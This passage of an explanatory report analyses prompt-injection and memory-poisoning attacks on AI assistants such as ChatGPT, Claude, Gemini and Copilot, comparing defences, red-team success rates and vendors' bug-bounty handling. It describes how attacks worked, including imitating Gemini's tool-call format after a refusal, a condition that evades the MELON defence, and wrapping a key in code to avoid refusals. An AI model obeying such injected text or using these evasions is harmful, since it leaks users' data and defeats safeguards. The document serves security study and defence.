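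Hardy also points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Page summaries have a similar history. In an assistant with no private data, a hostile page could only spoil the summary. Once the vendor adds memory or Gmail, the same page may be able to change or reveal what the user has stored, even if the summary feature hasn't changed.

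Tymshare could not easily fix the compiler by checking file names, because some customers had good reason to send output to another directory, and a list of forbidden files would need revising whenever someone created a new file that needed protection. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. OpenAI's `url_safe` also grew more complicated and still let Bing's redirects through.

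Hardy's remedy was *capabilities*. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive one from the customer for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents.

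A language model is harder to fix than the compiler in the classic confused deputy example, because the compiler had separate code for its two jobs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relate protection against these attacks to *information-flow integrity*, which broadly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted actions. A model generates each tool call from everything in its context window, so any page in that window could influence any call.

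If the authority explanation is right, similar injected text should do more harm where the assistant can do more. Oasis Security's two attacks on Claude support this. On the website, a link's hidden prompt could steal earlier conversations. In the desktop app with the Filesystem Server installed, a prompt from the same kind of link could also access files on the user's computer.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. When Tenable's planted website made ChatGPT give a false answer, ChatGPT used no private data or special permission. It only had to accept the page's claims or follow its instructions.

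### What the differences between products add

Claude allows the most direct comparison because one company built both versions. The website put the prompt from a link in the input box and left it unsent, while the desktop app sent it automatically. Different models probably didn't cause this, since the app sent the text before any model had read it. Anthropic had carried the convenient link over to the app without the step in which the user agrees to the prompt. The feature explanation accounts for the parameter the two versions share, and the authority explanation accounts for the extra danger in the app, which gave an outsider's words the user's authority.

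Memory notices also support the authority explanation. ChatGPT and Gemini both displayed a notice when an outsider's text changed their memory. In Varonis's demonstration, Copilot returned an ordinary summary, and Varonis mentions no notice. All three products saved the attacker's note, and a notice could not prevent this because it appears only after the software has changed the memory. Gemini's other protection provides stronger evidence. Embrace The Red describes how Gemini generally refused to use its memory tool while reading a document but used it once the user had typed "yes", so its response depended on who seemed to be making the request.

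ChatGPT's isolated browsing model supports two of the explanations. Tenable found ChatGPT "extremely susceptible" to injection while browsing, but had to pass a second instruction to the main model to reach the user's memories. Varonis did not need this second step in Copilot, which sent out private data when pages it had fetched told it to. Limiting the browsing model's access therefore made it harder to steal data from ChatGPT, as the authority explanation predicts. The protection still failed because the main model obeyed an instruction in what looked like its own earlier reply, which is the kind of error the model explanation predicts.

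If these shared weaknesses come from the access that assistants are given, a vendor can address them without waiting for better models, because its own software controls which data and tools each part of the assistant can reach.

### Why one patch cannot repair every product

Different products often have the same flaw because they use the same *software library*, a package of code that many developers build into their own programs. Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini used the same library to extract text from PDFs, and a malformed file could crash it. The library's maintainers would fix the code once and release a new version. OpenAI and Google could use the flaw's CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, to check whether they had the faulty version. Each company would stay exposed until it installed the new version, but neither would have to write its own fix.

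Nobody maintains a common library for prompt links or assistant memory. Tenable reports that OpenAI protected ChatGPT's website by checking the browser's `Sec-Fetch-Site` header. Anthropic could not have copied that check into Claude Desktop, because the app receives its links from the operating system. Anthropic's website already waited for the user to submit a linked prompt, but that safeguard did not protect the app.

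Some products share components. Microsoft built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4, and ChatGPT's search appears to rely partly on Bing. A model trained to resist injection could help every product that uses it. It would not help companies that train their own models, and it could not stop an app from sending a prompt the user never approved.

One could object that "the same vulnerability" is the wrong name for unrelated programming errors. Claude's message box hid HTML tags, ChatGPT's website hid part of a code block, and Copilot ran prompts because of an undocumented parameter. A programmer who fixed one would learn almost nothing about fixing the others.

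News coverage sometimes attributes different weaknesses to the same flaw. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that four attacks published in July 2026 share one flaw. In the first, the security company Manifold Security took control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, but it never checks that the click is real, so another extension can fake it with six lines of code. The attack doesn't require a model to mistake data for an instruction, and checking that the click is real should stop it. The authority explanation still applies in part, because the fake click uses access that the user gave to Claude.

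Individual vulnerabilities need separate reports and repairs, but they seem to share an underlying weakness. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers when Tenable made Gemini's browsing tool send the user's saved information to an outside server. Gemini refused the direct request as suspicious, but complied when Tenable imitated the format of its internal tool calls, which its "Show thinking" feature had revealed. Google's earlier repairs worked, but the theft still succeeded because an outsider's text could direct a tool that had access to private data.

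These weaknesses resemble SQL injection more than a flaw in a shared library. Many programmers independently made the mistake that allows SQL injection, and each website needed its own repair. Those programmers could all adopt the same remedy, parameterised queries. Language models have no equivalent, so each vendor has to combine several partial protections and test them in its own product.

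## Defences in the model and in the design of the assistant

Many of the fixes described so far close a single route. OpenAI, for example, used the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header to stop links from running prompts. Vendors also try to make the assistant as a whole harder to turn against its user. They can train the model to resist injected instructions, screen the text it reads, restrict what that text can cause, or control what enters memory. Planted memories are difficult for all of these defences because saving a preference is normal behaviour for an assistant.

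### Training models to rank instructions

Developers first tried to control models through the prompt alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers added lines such as "browsing: disable", which attackers countered with "browsing: enable". In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and the model learns to follow the one from the higher-ranked source. The Model Spec's chain of command is such a ranking.

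OpenAI now also trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red, a model built to find weaknesses in them (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The test also uses GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other attackers.

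An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involved controlling a computer's screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The table gives results for newer models. "Gray Swan" is a security company that collected attacks from a public competition, and the labs tested their models on a fixed selection of them.

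| Test | Model | Tries per scenario | Could the attacker adapt? | Attacked successfully at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 27.0% |
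| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | Yes, against earlier models | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Screen control (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | Yes | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Yes | 11 of 129 scenarios |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in one Gray Swan test and 27.0% in the other, probably because OpenAI's set includes later attacks. Anthropic also tested Claude without extra safeguards, whereas OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

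A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's test. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be:

`1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%`

The reported figure is only 20.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. An attacker may therefore gain more by switching to a different kind of task than by repeating a failed attack.

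In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% on Opus 4.8 in the same scenarios. But in about a third of the scenarios, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded. An attacker who can post the same text on thousands of pages can tolerate a low success rate. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that its test deliberately favours the attacker, because a real attacker does not know the victim's set-up and risks discovery with each attempt.

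Progress is uneven even within one company. Without safeguards, browsing attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7% on Claude Mythos 5. In Anthropic's Gray Swan test, two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A rate for a company's flagship model may therefore not apply to the model a particular user gets.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes how Google hardened Gemini 2.5. On Gray Swan's public tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time on Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% on Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One open model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around workplace tasks, also reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.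 xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 33% on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions.

These figures are weak evidence about attacks on memory, because the Gray Swan attacks are meant to cause serious actions such as stealing data, destroying files or making payments. An attack that only saved a preference for one insurance company would not count as a success. Ranking instructions by source also does not help with prompts in links, because they count as the user's own.

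### Classifiers that screen incoming text

A vendor can also have a second, usually smaller model check outside text before the main model acts on it. Adding this check doesn't require retraining the main model. Anthropic runs *probes* that inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions. Microsoft uses the screening product Prompt Shields, among other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

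Classifiers do well against known attacks. VentureBeat reports that Meta's PromptGuard 2 classifier and a second checker together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. However, an attacker who can test different wordings may find one that the classifier fails to detect.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers of this kind. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. In one method, a program wrote attacks, scored their results and modified the best ones for the next round. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows the program's results against injection defences.

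| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Software repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The model trains on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A classifier screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier screens the text | 71% |
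| MELON | The model runs twice, and software compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Some of these defences had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can evade it, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. The attacker added a condition telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise, so that the second run would not repeat the call.

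The attacks that got past classifiers often looked harmless. One was a false statement that company policy required the assistant to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. A classifier cannot detect the falsehood from the text alone. Blocking every such sentence would also block genuine workplace instructions, and the classifiers already had higher false-alarm rates than the other defences.

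The attack program had an advantage over most real attackers because it received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Human participants received less feedback, but they collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, compared with 69% for the program. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. For example, a classifier might catch a standard promotional prompt that a company has copied, although a user could have good reason to send the same words.

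Anthropic cites this research in its system card for Opus 5 as a reason to test against attackers who adapt. In a setting called auto mode, Anthropic also combines its probes, which check incoming content, with a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. In the browsing test, auto mode reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios from 11 to none.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates this result. When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 2.3% for 129 scenarios. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios are typical of real use. Anthropic gave its attackers ten tries in each scenario and does not say whether they developed their attacks with auto mode switched on. Nasr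 and colleagues found that combinations of classifiers failed when the attacker could adapt to them.

Probes alone are less effective. In the coding test, they cut the scenarios in which Opus 5 failed from 13 to 4, but attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded almost as often with probes (0.41% of attempts) as without them (0.45%).

### CaMeL and the request to summarise a page

Some researchers start from the assumption that a model will sometimes obey the text it reads, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a system, called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of it, describes four main parts:

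- A *planning model* receives the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. It does not see outside text.
- A *reading model* extracts information from outside text. It cannot use tools.
- An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches labels to the data that the reading model extracts.
- A *policy* checks each tool call, the data in it and the labels on that data, then allows or denies the call.

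Suppose a user asks for a summary of the travel insurance article in which an attacker has planted an instruction to remember that the user trusts Acme:

1. The planning model writes a program that fetches the page, gets a summary from the reading model and displays it. The user did not mention memory, so the program contains no call to the memory tool.
2. The interpreter fetches the page and passes its text to the reading model.
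3. The reading model may obey the planted sentence, but it can only return text. At worst, the summary includes an instruction to save a preference for Acme.
4. The interpreter labels the summary as coming from the page and displays it. It makes only the tool calls in the program, so it saves nothing.

In CaMeL, a summary of a web page cannot add a step to the program that the system runs. ChatGPT's separate browsing model did not provide this protection, because it passed its output to a main model that could still call the memory tool.

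The policy matters if the user asks the assistant to summarise the page and remember the main points. In that case, the program includes a call to save the summary to memory. The policy can deny the call because the label shows that the text came from a web page, but only if the vendor has written a rule against saving such text. That rule would also block the save that the user asked for. Without it, the preference for Acme could enter memory as one of the main points.

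CaMeL cannot make the summary accurate, and it offers little protection against a prompt in a link. If the linked prompt asks the assistant to write a summary and save a memory, and the user sends it, the planning model treats both as the user's requests and includes the memory call in the program.

In longer chats, the planning model needs to know what the assistant said before so that it can understand a reply such as "yes" or "the second one". If it receives an earlier summary as ordinary text, Tenable's conversation injection could work again. Saved memories raise the same problem, because a planted note could influence every new plan if the planning model reads it as trusted information about the user.

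### What planning in advance costs

The planning model must write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what format each tool will return. For the original tests of *CaMeL*, developers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested a version for several cooperating agents, also required this step and describes it as a modest, one-time job.

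A more serious drawback is that the assistant cannot freely change its plan in response to what it reads. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that such systems lose the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, a user might ask an assistant to do whatever their landlord's email requests. The assistant has to read the email to plan the task, but if an email can determine the plan, an attacker can forge one to do the same.

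*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes branches into the program to prepare for different situations. These plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that did not execute in a given run.

An attacker can also manipulate which branch the assistant takes. Suppose the plan is to buy a train ticket if it costs less than a flight, and otherwise to buy the flight. A hostile page can list a falsely high train fare so that the assistant buys the flight. The attacker has then chosen the outcome even though the assistant followed the plan correctly. The paper calls this *branch steering*.

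Tracking where data came from can still help prevent leaks through allowed services, which a list of those services cannot do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send email. Isolating it from the rest of the network does not stop it from emailing private data to an attacker, but CaMeL can check the origin of the data in each message. The same paper warns that the limited form of Python CaMeL uses for its plans makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go. Microsoft has developed its own data-tracking system, FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as a way to prevent indirect injection through fixed rules.

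### Labels and risk scores for saved memories

A label on outside text is useful for memory only if the assistant saves it with the note. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Syed Hassan Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, recommends storing each memory with its source, its date, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. If the score is high, the assistant would reject the memory, isolate it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user.

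The score rises by 30 points for wording intended to last, such as "from now on", and by another 30 for a company or contact new to the system. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a change to sensitive information such as bank details adds 20. The score also depends on the source, with an unknown web page rated riskier than a company's own documents. Faizan would check the memory again when the assistant retrieves it.

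His demonstration program shows why the second check matters. A hostile page recommends a fake travel company, and the program saves the recommendation with the label "unverified". Two simulated assistants with the same memory then answer a question about urgent travel changes. One ignores the label and repeats the recommendation, while the other checks the memory by calculating a risk score and sends the user to an official travel site.

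But the second assistant's rules are easy to get around. Each of five warning signs adds 25 points, and the assistant rejects a memory that scores 50 or more. The note "User prefers Acme for insurance" has only one warning sign, the lack of confirmation, so it scores 25 and the program would introduce it with the words "Based on verified memory". A genuine note such as "User's booking contact is anna@rail.example" would score 75 and be rejected if the user had not confirmed it, because it also includes a domain name and the words "booking" and "contact". Faizan presents the program as a simplified concept, so these errors do not rule out a better version. But they show that wording alone is a poor way to detect an attack once a model has rewritten the attacker's instruction as a plain preference.

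A consumer assistant might instead add the label to the context window and leave the model to interpret it. This may be unreliable, because in experiments by Ye and colleagues the style of a text affected models more than its label did. Ordinary software could enforce the label more reliably by keeping unconfirmed notes out of the context window whenever the user asks for a recommendation. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* makes a related criticism of Forcepoint's proposal, that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how the agent treats a memory that gets through.

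Filters that check memories before storage, such as AM-Sentry, have the same difficulty with harmless-looking notes. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* describes a tool with published results of 92.5% recall and no false alarms, meaning it missed 7.5% of the malicious test cases. The tool can also restore an earlier version of the memory, which would help after someone discovers an attack.

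### Expiry and a history of changes

An assistant could delete old memories automatically, a defence listed in a summary published by Plushcap. Under the earlier formula for repeated chats, expiry after five relevant chats would limit the risk of an affected answer to 20% for the hypothetical assistant that saves half of planted notes. Without expiry, the risk would reach 48% after thirty relevant chats.

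Expiry does not protect the first few chats after an attacker plants a note, and the attacker can plant it again. Deleting some genuine memories, such as a nut allergy, would also be dangerous. A vendor could delete only the memories that users have not confirmed, but this requires a reliable record of which ones they have.

Faizan also recommends keeping a record of where each memory came from, how the software extracted it and when it changed. This record would provide the reliable dates that Rehberger could not get from ChatGPT's list of memories. It would help most after a user becomes suspicious, but TechRadar notes that many people never look at their assistant's memory settings.

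Software, rather than the user, could watch for suspicious use of memory. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that for attacks on certain agents to succeed, the agent had to retrieve a memory before sending an email. Detecting this sequence depends on seeing the agent call a tool to retrieve the memory. ChatGPT loads saved notes automatically, so there may be no such call to see, and an attack that plants a recommendation does not require an email.

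### Asking the user before saving

Asking the user for confirmation lets them reject a planted note before it affects anything. There is some evidence that asking also helps with other actions. In tests for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that it disrupted the attack, which relied on the model acting immediately.

OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated workplace tasks, the policy reduced the share of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy, at 4.5% against 4.3%. The results suggest that such a policy helps less when the model is already careful, but they are only indirect evidence about injected text because the tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

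The product's own software should ask for confirmation with a button outside the chat. A button that displays the exact note and its source would be much harder for an attacker to misuse than the typed "yes" in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

An assistant that asks about every memory would train its users to approve the requests. Most of Anthropic's Claude Code testers let even a clearly dangerous command through. A planted memory such as "User prefers Acme for insurance" would be harder to spot because it would look much like the genuine preferences users had approved before. The assistant could ask less often by asking only about notes influenced by outside text, but it would have to know which notes those are.

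### Automatic memory and outside text

A vendor could avoid most of these judgements by blocking memory writes whenever the assistant has read outside text. The block would have to last for the rest of the chat, because Gemini's protection failed one message after Gemini read a document. It would stop the memory writes that Rehberger, Tenable and Varonis achieved through pages and files, provided no background process later saved the same text.

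A strict block would also stop much of what automatic memory is for. Suppose a user planning a trip to Japan asks for restaurants in Kyoto. The assistant searches the web, and the user then mentions a nut allergy. The assistant cannot save the allergy because the chat already contains web pages. The user would have to repeat it in a new chat or enter it in the settings.

A less restrictive rule would let a separate model write memories from the user's own messages, without access to anything the assistant had read. This model could save the allergy, but if the user wrote "I liked the second one", the message alone would not identify the restaurant. The model would need the search results, where an attacker could have planted a name or an instruction. It would also need a record of which user messages began as a prompt in a link, because otherwise it would save a company's request to be remembered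 as if the user had written it.

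## How vendors handle and fix reported vulnerabilities

Vendors often learn from outside researchers that a defence has failed. Many run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays for reports of security flaws, through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher keeps the details private until the vendor has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed.

### From submission to publication

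A report usually goes through five stages:

1. The researcher submits a description of the attack, with steps to repeat it.
2. In *triage*, staff at the vendor or the platform decide whether the report fits the programme's rules, whether someone has already sent it, and how urgent it is.
3. An engineer reproduces the attack and looks for the cause.
4. The vendor changes the product, and ideally the researcher tests the change.
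5. The researcher publishes, usually on a date that both sides have accepted.

Tenable struggled to submit TRA-2025-11, its report on writing to ChatGPT's memory through a blog comment. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, and an automatic reply directed it to Bugcrowd. A week later, OpenAI referred Tenable to Bugcrowd twice more, although Tenable had explained that it could not use the platform. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report the same day. Tenable's timeline lists no reply to its next six requests for updates.

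Tenable does not explain why it could not use Bugcrowd, but the confidentiality terms are one possible reason. OpenAI requires researchers who report through Bugcrowd to keep a flaw secret until it authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days.

OpenAI got much further in fixing TRA-2025-22, which covers links that made ChatGPT run a prompt. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025. A week later, OpenAI had given 1% of users a fix, and on 30 April it told Tenable that everyone had it. On 6 May, Tenable found that the attack still worked, and two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas for a fix. At the end of June, Tenable warned that it would publish in two weeks. On 11 July, three days before the planned date, OpenAI announced the protection based on `Sec-Fetch-Site`.

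### Why the attacks are hard to reproduce

A conventional flaw usually behaves the same way every time. A model may obey an injected instruction in one run and refuse it in the next. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is:

`(1 − p)^k`

An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about 34% of the time, so a triager who stopped after three attempts could easily reject a genuine report. The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails five times in a row, the fix probably had some effect, because an unrepaired product would produce that result only 3% of the time. If the attack used to work 10% of the time, an unrepaired product would produce the same five failures 59% of the time. The tester would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

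Rehberger had trouble reproducing his own attack on Claude, which uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account. He writes on Embrace The Red that it worked on the first try, before he had started recording, and then failed for a long time. The attacker's access key, which was readable in the prompt, was especially likely to trigger a refusal. Encoding the key did not help reliably, but surrounding it with harmless code did. A triager who tested one of the failed versions would have seen Claude block the attack.

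The product can also change during an investigation, as when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Tenable had to repeat some of its ChatGPT tests. The choice of model matters too. PromptArmor demonstrated the file upload in Claude Cowork with Claude Haiku, then got it to work with Opus 4.5, which resists injection better.

Even after reproducing an attack, engineers may disagree about where the fault lies. Tenable's theft of data through a blog comment depended on weaknesses in two models, in the website's display, and in `url_safe`, and a different team could be responsible for each. OpenAI could stop the published attack by fixing any one of these weaknesses, but the others could still be used in another attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for only one vulnerability per report. That makes individual fixes easier to assign, but a triager who sees only one part of an attack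 may underestimate what that part can do when combined with others.

### The dispute over safety and security

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded "model safety issues", saying that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

OpenAI applied this exclusion in May 2024, when it closed Rehberger's first report on writing to ChatGPT's memory. It acted only after he sent SpAIware, an attack that also leaked data. Embrace The Red notes that the fix, released that September, still allowed writes to memory. OpenAI therefore treated the leak as a security flaw but did not change its decision about memory writes.

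Anthropic initially closed a report from Rehberger for the same reason, even though he had demonstrated a leak. According to Embrace The Red, he reported the file upload on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope, saying the problem was one of model safety. On 30 October it reversed the decision, confirmed that such data theft was in scope, and blamed a fault in its process. The company had accepted a similar report before. Willison (2024) quotes an announcement that Anthropic had fixed a data leak through images in Claude's iPhone app.

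Rehberger objected to the closure: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He classifies a problem by who causes the harm, whereas OpenAI classifies it by whether engineers can fix a specific bug. He would therefore count a memory write caused by a hostile web page as a security flaw, while OpenAI might count it as a general weakness of the model.

OpenAI's test is reasonable for deciding which team should receive a report, since a security engineer cannot patch a model's tendency to follow instructions. But it is a poor way to decide whether the problem needs fixing. Ordinary software can restrict what the model does. For example, Gemini's limits on sensitive tools did not stop Rehberger, but they were product changes that a security team could make and test.

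It is hardest to decide whether a memory write counts as a security vulnerability when it leaks no data. OpenAI excludes problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they have an additional "directly verifiable security impact". A changed memory is easy to verify because it appears in the user's settings and loads in a new chat. If opening a web page let a stranger add a contact to someone's address book, most people would call that a security flaw, even if the stranger could not read the other contacts.

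A researcher who wants a vendor to act on a memory write caused by prompt injection has a strong incentive to combine it with a data leak, as Rehberger did. The vendor can then fix the leak without preventing the write. Three months after OpenAI fixed the leak in its Mac app, Tenable reported a memory write that could be combined with a new way to send data out. Even repeated fixes of this kind could leave in place recommendations that companies have planted in an assistant's memory.

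### What the bounty rules now cover

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems its security programme would not accept. It covers attacks in which outside text reliably takes control of a user's agent, or makes it do something harmful or leak private data. The two bounty teams can transfer reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme should now reach the right team.

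For Microsoft and Perplexity, the table gives their decisions on individual reports, which reveal less than written rules would.

| Company | Prompt injection | Memory write that leaks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security programme (November 2025) | Only with a directly verifiable security impact | Excluded in Rehberger's case |
| OpenAI, safety programme (2026) | Harmful actions and leaks, if the attack works at least 50% of the time | Possible, if OpenAI accepts that the memory causes material harm |
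| Google | Unauthorised actions, data theft and "context manipulation" | Probably "context manipulation" |
| Anthropic | Written policy excludes adversarial testing of models, but Anthropic accepts data theft | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Fixed Reprompt and CoSnitch | Fixed CoSnitch, which included a memory write |
| Perplexity | Fixed an attack reported by Brave and rejected one reported by LayerX | No known decision |

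OpenAI's 50% success-rate threshold helps triagers reproduce a reported attack, but it measures danger poorly. If 100,000 people ask an assistant to summarise a page and its injected text works 1% of the time, the attack still succeeds against about 1,000 of them. The ShadowLeak email, which OpenAI found worked 50% of the time, would only just have met the threshold.

The safety programme lists agent products such as OpenAI's browser. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that it also covers connectors and other ChatGPT tools, with a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a proposed fix. A note telling ChatGPT to dismiss security warnings might count as material harm, but a preference for one insurance company probably would not, even though it could cost the user money.

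Google sets a separate maximum reward for each category of attack. SecurityWeek reports up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product, and up to $15,000 for data theft. Particle News reports a limit of $5,000 for context manipulation, and bonuses that can raise a single reward to $30,000. A planted memory also changes the victim's data, so a researcher could argue for the higher category, which could quadruple the base reward.

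Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer another way to classify memory attacks. Google defines a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, and an abuse risk as a useful feature that needs protection against large-scale misuse. Summary buttons fit the abuse category well, because saving a preference is legitimate but thousands of companies could exploit it. A memory planted in one person's account fits that category less well, because the attack does not depend on scale.

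Anthropic's policy covers cross-site request forgery, so a forged request that wrote to Claude's memory should be in scope. A web page that used prompt injection to make Claude write the same memory might fall under the exclusion for "content issues with model prompts and responses". Anthropic takes safety reports at a different address. The policy was still dated February 2025 in 2026, so the exclusions apparently did not change after the reversal in Rehberger's case. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but does not promise payment.

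### How long the fixes took

BeyondMachines gives exact dates for Reprompt. Varonis gives only the month it reported CoSnitch, and the United Nations University (UNU) gives the same month and patch date. Oasis Security has not published the dates of its reports on Claudy Day and PromptFiction.

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Days | What the fix covered | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware (ChatGPT) | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 90 | The image leak in the Mac app | Memory writes from pages and documents |
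| TRA-2025-11 (ChatGPT) | 30 December 2024 | No fix recorded | Unknown | Nothing at publication | The memory write; its later status is unclear |
| TRA-2025-22 (ChatGPT) | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 | Prompts that ran from a link | Links could still fill the prompt box |
| Brave's attack (Comet) | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025, apparently | 19 | The published attack, in Brave's tests that day | Gaps that Brave found later |
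| CometJacking (Comet) | 27 August 2025 | No confirmed fix | Unknown | Nothing confirmed | Possibly the whole attack |
| Reprompt (Copilot) | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | The attack Varonis described | The flaws in CoSnitch |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 | Automatic opening of most links in emails | Leaks through a choice of public pages |
| File upload (Claude) | 25 October 2025 | Not by 15 July 2026 | At least 263 | Nothing known | Uploads to an attacker's account |
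| CoSnitch (Copilot) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 | All three flaws, according to Varonis | Unknown |
| Claudy Day (Claude) | Date not published | Hidden text by 18 March 2026; redirect by 15 July | Unknown | Hidden text in prompts, then the open redirect | File upload |
| PromptFiction (Claude) | Date not published | By 15 July 2026 | Unknown | Prompts that the desktop app sent automatically | File upload |

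The date for TRA-2025-22 is when OpenAI told Tenable about the fix, and users may have received the fix earlier. For CoSnitch, the range allows for a report on any day in December. There are too few cases to rank the vendors, and researchers may be more likely to publish timelines when the wait was long.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt. When Microsoft released the Reprompt patch on 13 January, it already had a report of another parameter that ran prompts from a link. That route stayed open for 217 more days. A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged in January that the work was unfinished, saying the company was adding measures against "similar techniques" (SecurityWeek, *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*).

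*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) listed two flaws as open in March. According to Oasis Security, Anthropic had closed the redirect by July but not the file upload. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* had already linked the upload in Cowork to Rehberger's unfixed report. Anthropic had accepted that the flaw was in scope but had not closed it in almost nine months.

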